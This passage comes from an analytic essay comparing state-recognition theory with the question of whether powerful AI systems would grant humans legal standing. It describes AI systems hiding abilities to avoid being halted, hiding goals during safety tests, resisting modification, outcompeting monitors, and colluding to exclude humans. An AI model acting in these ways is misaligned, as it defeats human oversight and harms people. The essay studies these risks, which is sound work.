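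Sentience is a safer criterion because it does not depend on how humans compare with AI systems. But someone would still have to apply it, and Salib and Goldstein point out that scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. Some theories attribute it to the flow of information in the mind, others to quantum effects in the brain or the body's relationship to the world. Humans usually assume that other humans have experiences because humans are so alike. An AI system might not find that resemblance persuasive, especially if it had no experiences of its own.

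A sentience criterion would also admit AI systems if they were sentient, and their copies might greatly outnumber humans. Human interests would then count, but perhaps for only a small fraction of the total.

A test of self-governance would exclude infants and might gradually exclude some adults. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone who lets an AI assistant manage her schedule, then write her emails, and finally suggest her goals. She would remain sentient but govern herself less and less.

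The simplest criterion is being human, which Alexander and Simon treat as what makes a human being a natural person. It covers every human, and AI systems could not surpass humans on it. It would be harder to justify to an AI system. Chesterman cites the philosopher Peter Singer's view that species membership alone cannot justify excluding others. But being human could be sufficient for standing without being necessary, so AI systems could qualify on other grounds.

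Any criterion for human standing would leave the difficulty that declaratory writers face in international law, where governments often judge doubtful cases themselves. Humans could still argue, as Chen did for unrecognized states, that a right exists even when its holder cannot enforce it. That argument would give humans, and any AI system that accepted it, a basis for objecting to mistreatment. Such a claim helped the Baltic states recover their independence, but other governments continued to support it and the Soviet Union eventually weakened. Humans could not count on similar support or on AI systems becoming weaker.

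### Standing that AI systems confer

Conferred standing could protect people who failed every test of ability, much as other countries accepted the Congo as a state despite its weak government. AI systems could extend standing to all humans, including infants and people in comas, without first settling what consciousness is.

But the systems could also decide how much standing to confer. If personhood is a bundle that a community can take apart, as Leibo and colleagues propose, humans might keep their property and physical safety but have no say in decisions. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and non-citizens are already in a similar position. They cannot vote in many elections, but courts enforce their contracts, and few governments tax them so heavily that those contracts become worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Humans could rely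 on the same restraint only while AI systems gained from trading with them.

Even a firm right to be left alone, the minimum Crawford allows an unrecognized state, might not be enough to protect humans. An AI system that outbid humans for land and energy could ruin them without attacking anyone. The ban on force protects states from invasion but does not stop a richer buyer from raising the price of food. Mohseni accepts that humans would be no worse off than before if AI systems could get what they wanted without taking anything humans had.

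AI systems could also withdraw the standing they had conferred. If they disagreed about it, humans might have standing for only some systems, as Kosovo is a state for only some governments. Great powers tend to recognize new states together, but it is hard to say whether powerful AI systems would do the same.

Human standing might erode even if no AI system changed its policy. Mohseni considers a population in which AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Variants that share with humans then grow more slowly than variants that don't, unless someone penalizes those that don't. Suppose the sharing variants leave humans 20 percent of their resources, while monitors catch half of the non-sharing variants and confiscate 30 percent of the resources of those caught. The non-sharing variants would lose an average of 15 percent, less than the sharing variants give up, so they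 would take over. The danger grows if the monitors are themselves AI systems, because fewer of them will report violations as non-sharing variants spread.

### A rule adopted in advance

Lauterpacht thought states had a duty to recognize any community that qualified for statehood. Kilibarda thinks a prior rule, such as the UN Charter, can bind a state whether or not it has recognized another state. A duty like Lauterpacht's would leave AI systems to judge whether humans qualified. A prior rule that named humans directly would avoid that judgement.

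*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) suggests what such a rule could contain. It proposes separating an AI system's goals from the constraints on how it may pursue them, and basing those constraints on negative human rights, the rights not to be harmed or interfered with. Humans would not have to pass a test or wait for acceptance to be protected, but the constraints would not by themselves guarantee them an income or a vote.

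*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract under which AI systems would receive legal personhood. They would own their weights (the numbers that determine how they behave) and the computing resources they need to exist. These property rights would be as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. One objection is that a superintelligent system might abandon the contract once it had secured these rights. Part of the paper's reply is that the contract would also protect AI systems from one another.

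An AI system that expected more powerful successors might want a general rule protecting weaker parties. That is a better reason for loyalty than a need for human labour, because it could outlast human usefulness. But AI systems could instead protect one another through an agreement that left humans out, as European states long followed rules among themselves that they did not extend to African rulers.

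Mohseni argues that humans should secure commitments while they can still halt the development of more capable systems, because a later agreement would reflect the systems' greater bargaining power. Humans might act too late, since a system that expected them to halt it would have a reason to hide its abilities.

A rule adopted in time would still need someone to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein doubt that courts could enforce a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, because a breach would leave nobody to bring a claim. Mohseni concludes more broadly that once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI system, whose attitude to humans then matters, or a constraint built into the system itself. He counts such a constraint as a form of alignment, which in his model is the degree to which an AI system cares about human welfare.

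This weakens the comparison with Kilibarda's theory. The UN Charter has no enforcer above all states either, but a state that breaks it may face pressure from other states of similar strength. Humans could not pressure much stronger AI systems in that way, though other AI systems might.

Humans would therefore want to base their claim to standing on the declaratory theory, but the constitutive theory would better predict how far AI systems would respect that claim once humans had no leverage. A rule established beforehand offers the best chance of getting the claim respected, but only if humans can make AI systems that keep following the rule when nobody can force them to.

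### Where the comparison fails

The constitutive theory is less bleak for humans than for an isolated new state, because humans build and train the AI systems that would judge them, while a new state does not create the governments that decide whether to recognize it. Humans can therefore influence in advance how AI systems will treat them, though imperfectly. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI systems hid their goals during safety tests or resisted attempts to change them. Still, a rule built into a system's behavior could be more reliable than a promise from a foreign government that may lose the next election.

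States also recognize entities of the same legal kind as themselves. A government that respects another state's borders supports a rule that protects its own, and even a great power may need that rule one day. AI systems would have less to gain from protecting humans, because humans have different needs and can be harmed in different ways. The treatment of African rulers in the nineteenth century is a closer parallel, because European lawyers placed them in a different category. But colonized peoples later appealed to self-determination, which the colonial powers had accepted for others, when those powers were losing strength. AI systems might not accept any principle that humans could use in this way, and they might not weaken.

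Humans have no single government that could claim standing or sign an agreement for all of them. Salib and Goldstein, like Mohseni, often treat humanity as one party to simplify their models, but Mohseni also considers competition between human groups. If several groups can supply what AI systems need, they undercut one another until each receives only what it would have had without a deal. A group that alone controls something essential, such as advanced chips, can keep its position for much longer, but might not share the benefits. AI systems could therefore honor an agreement with one company or government while most people had no part in it.
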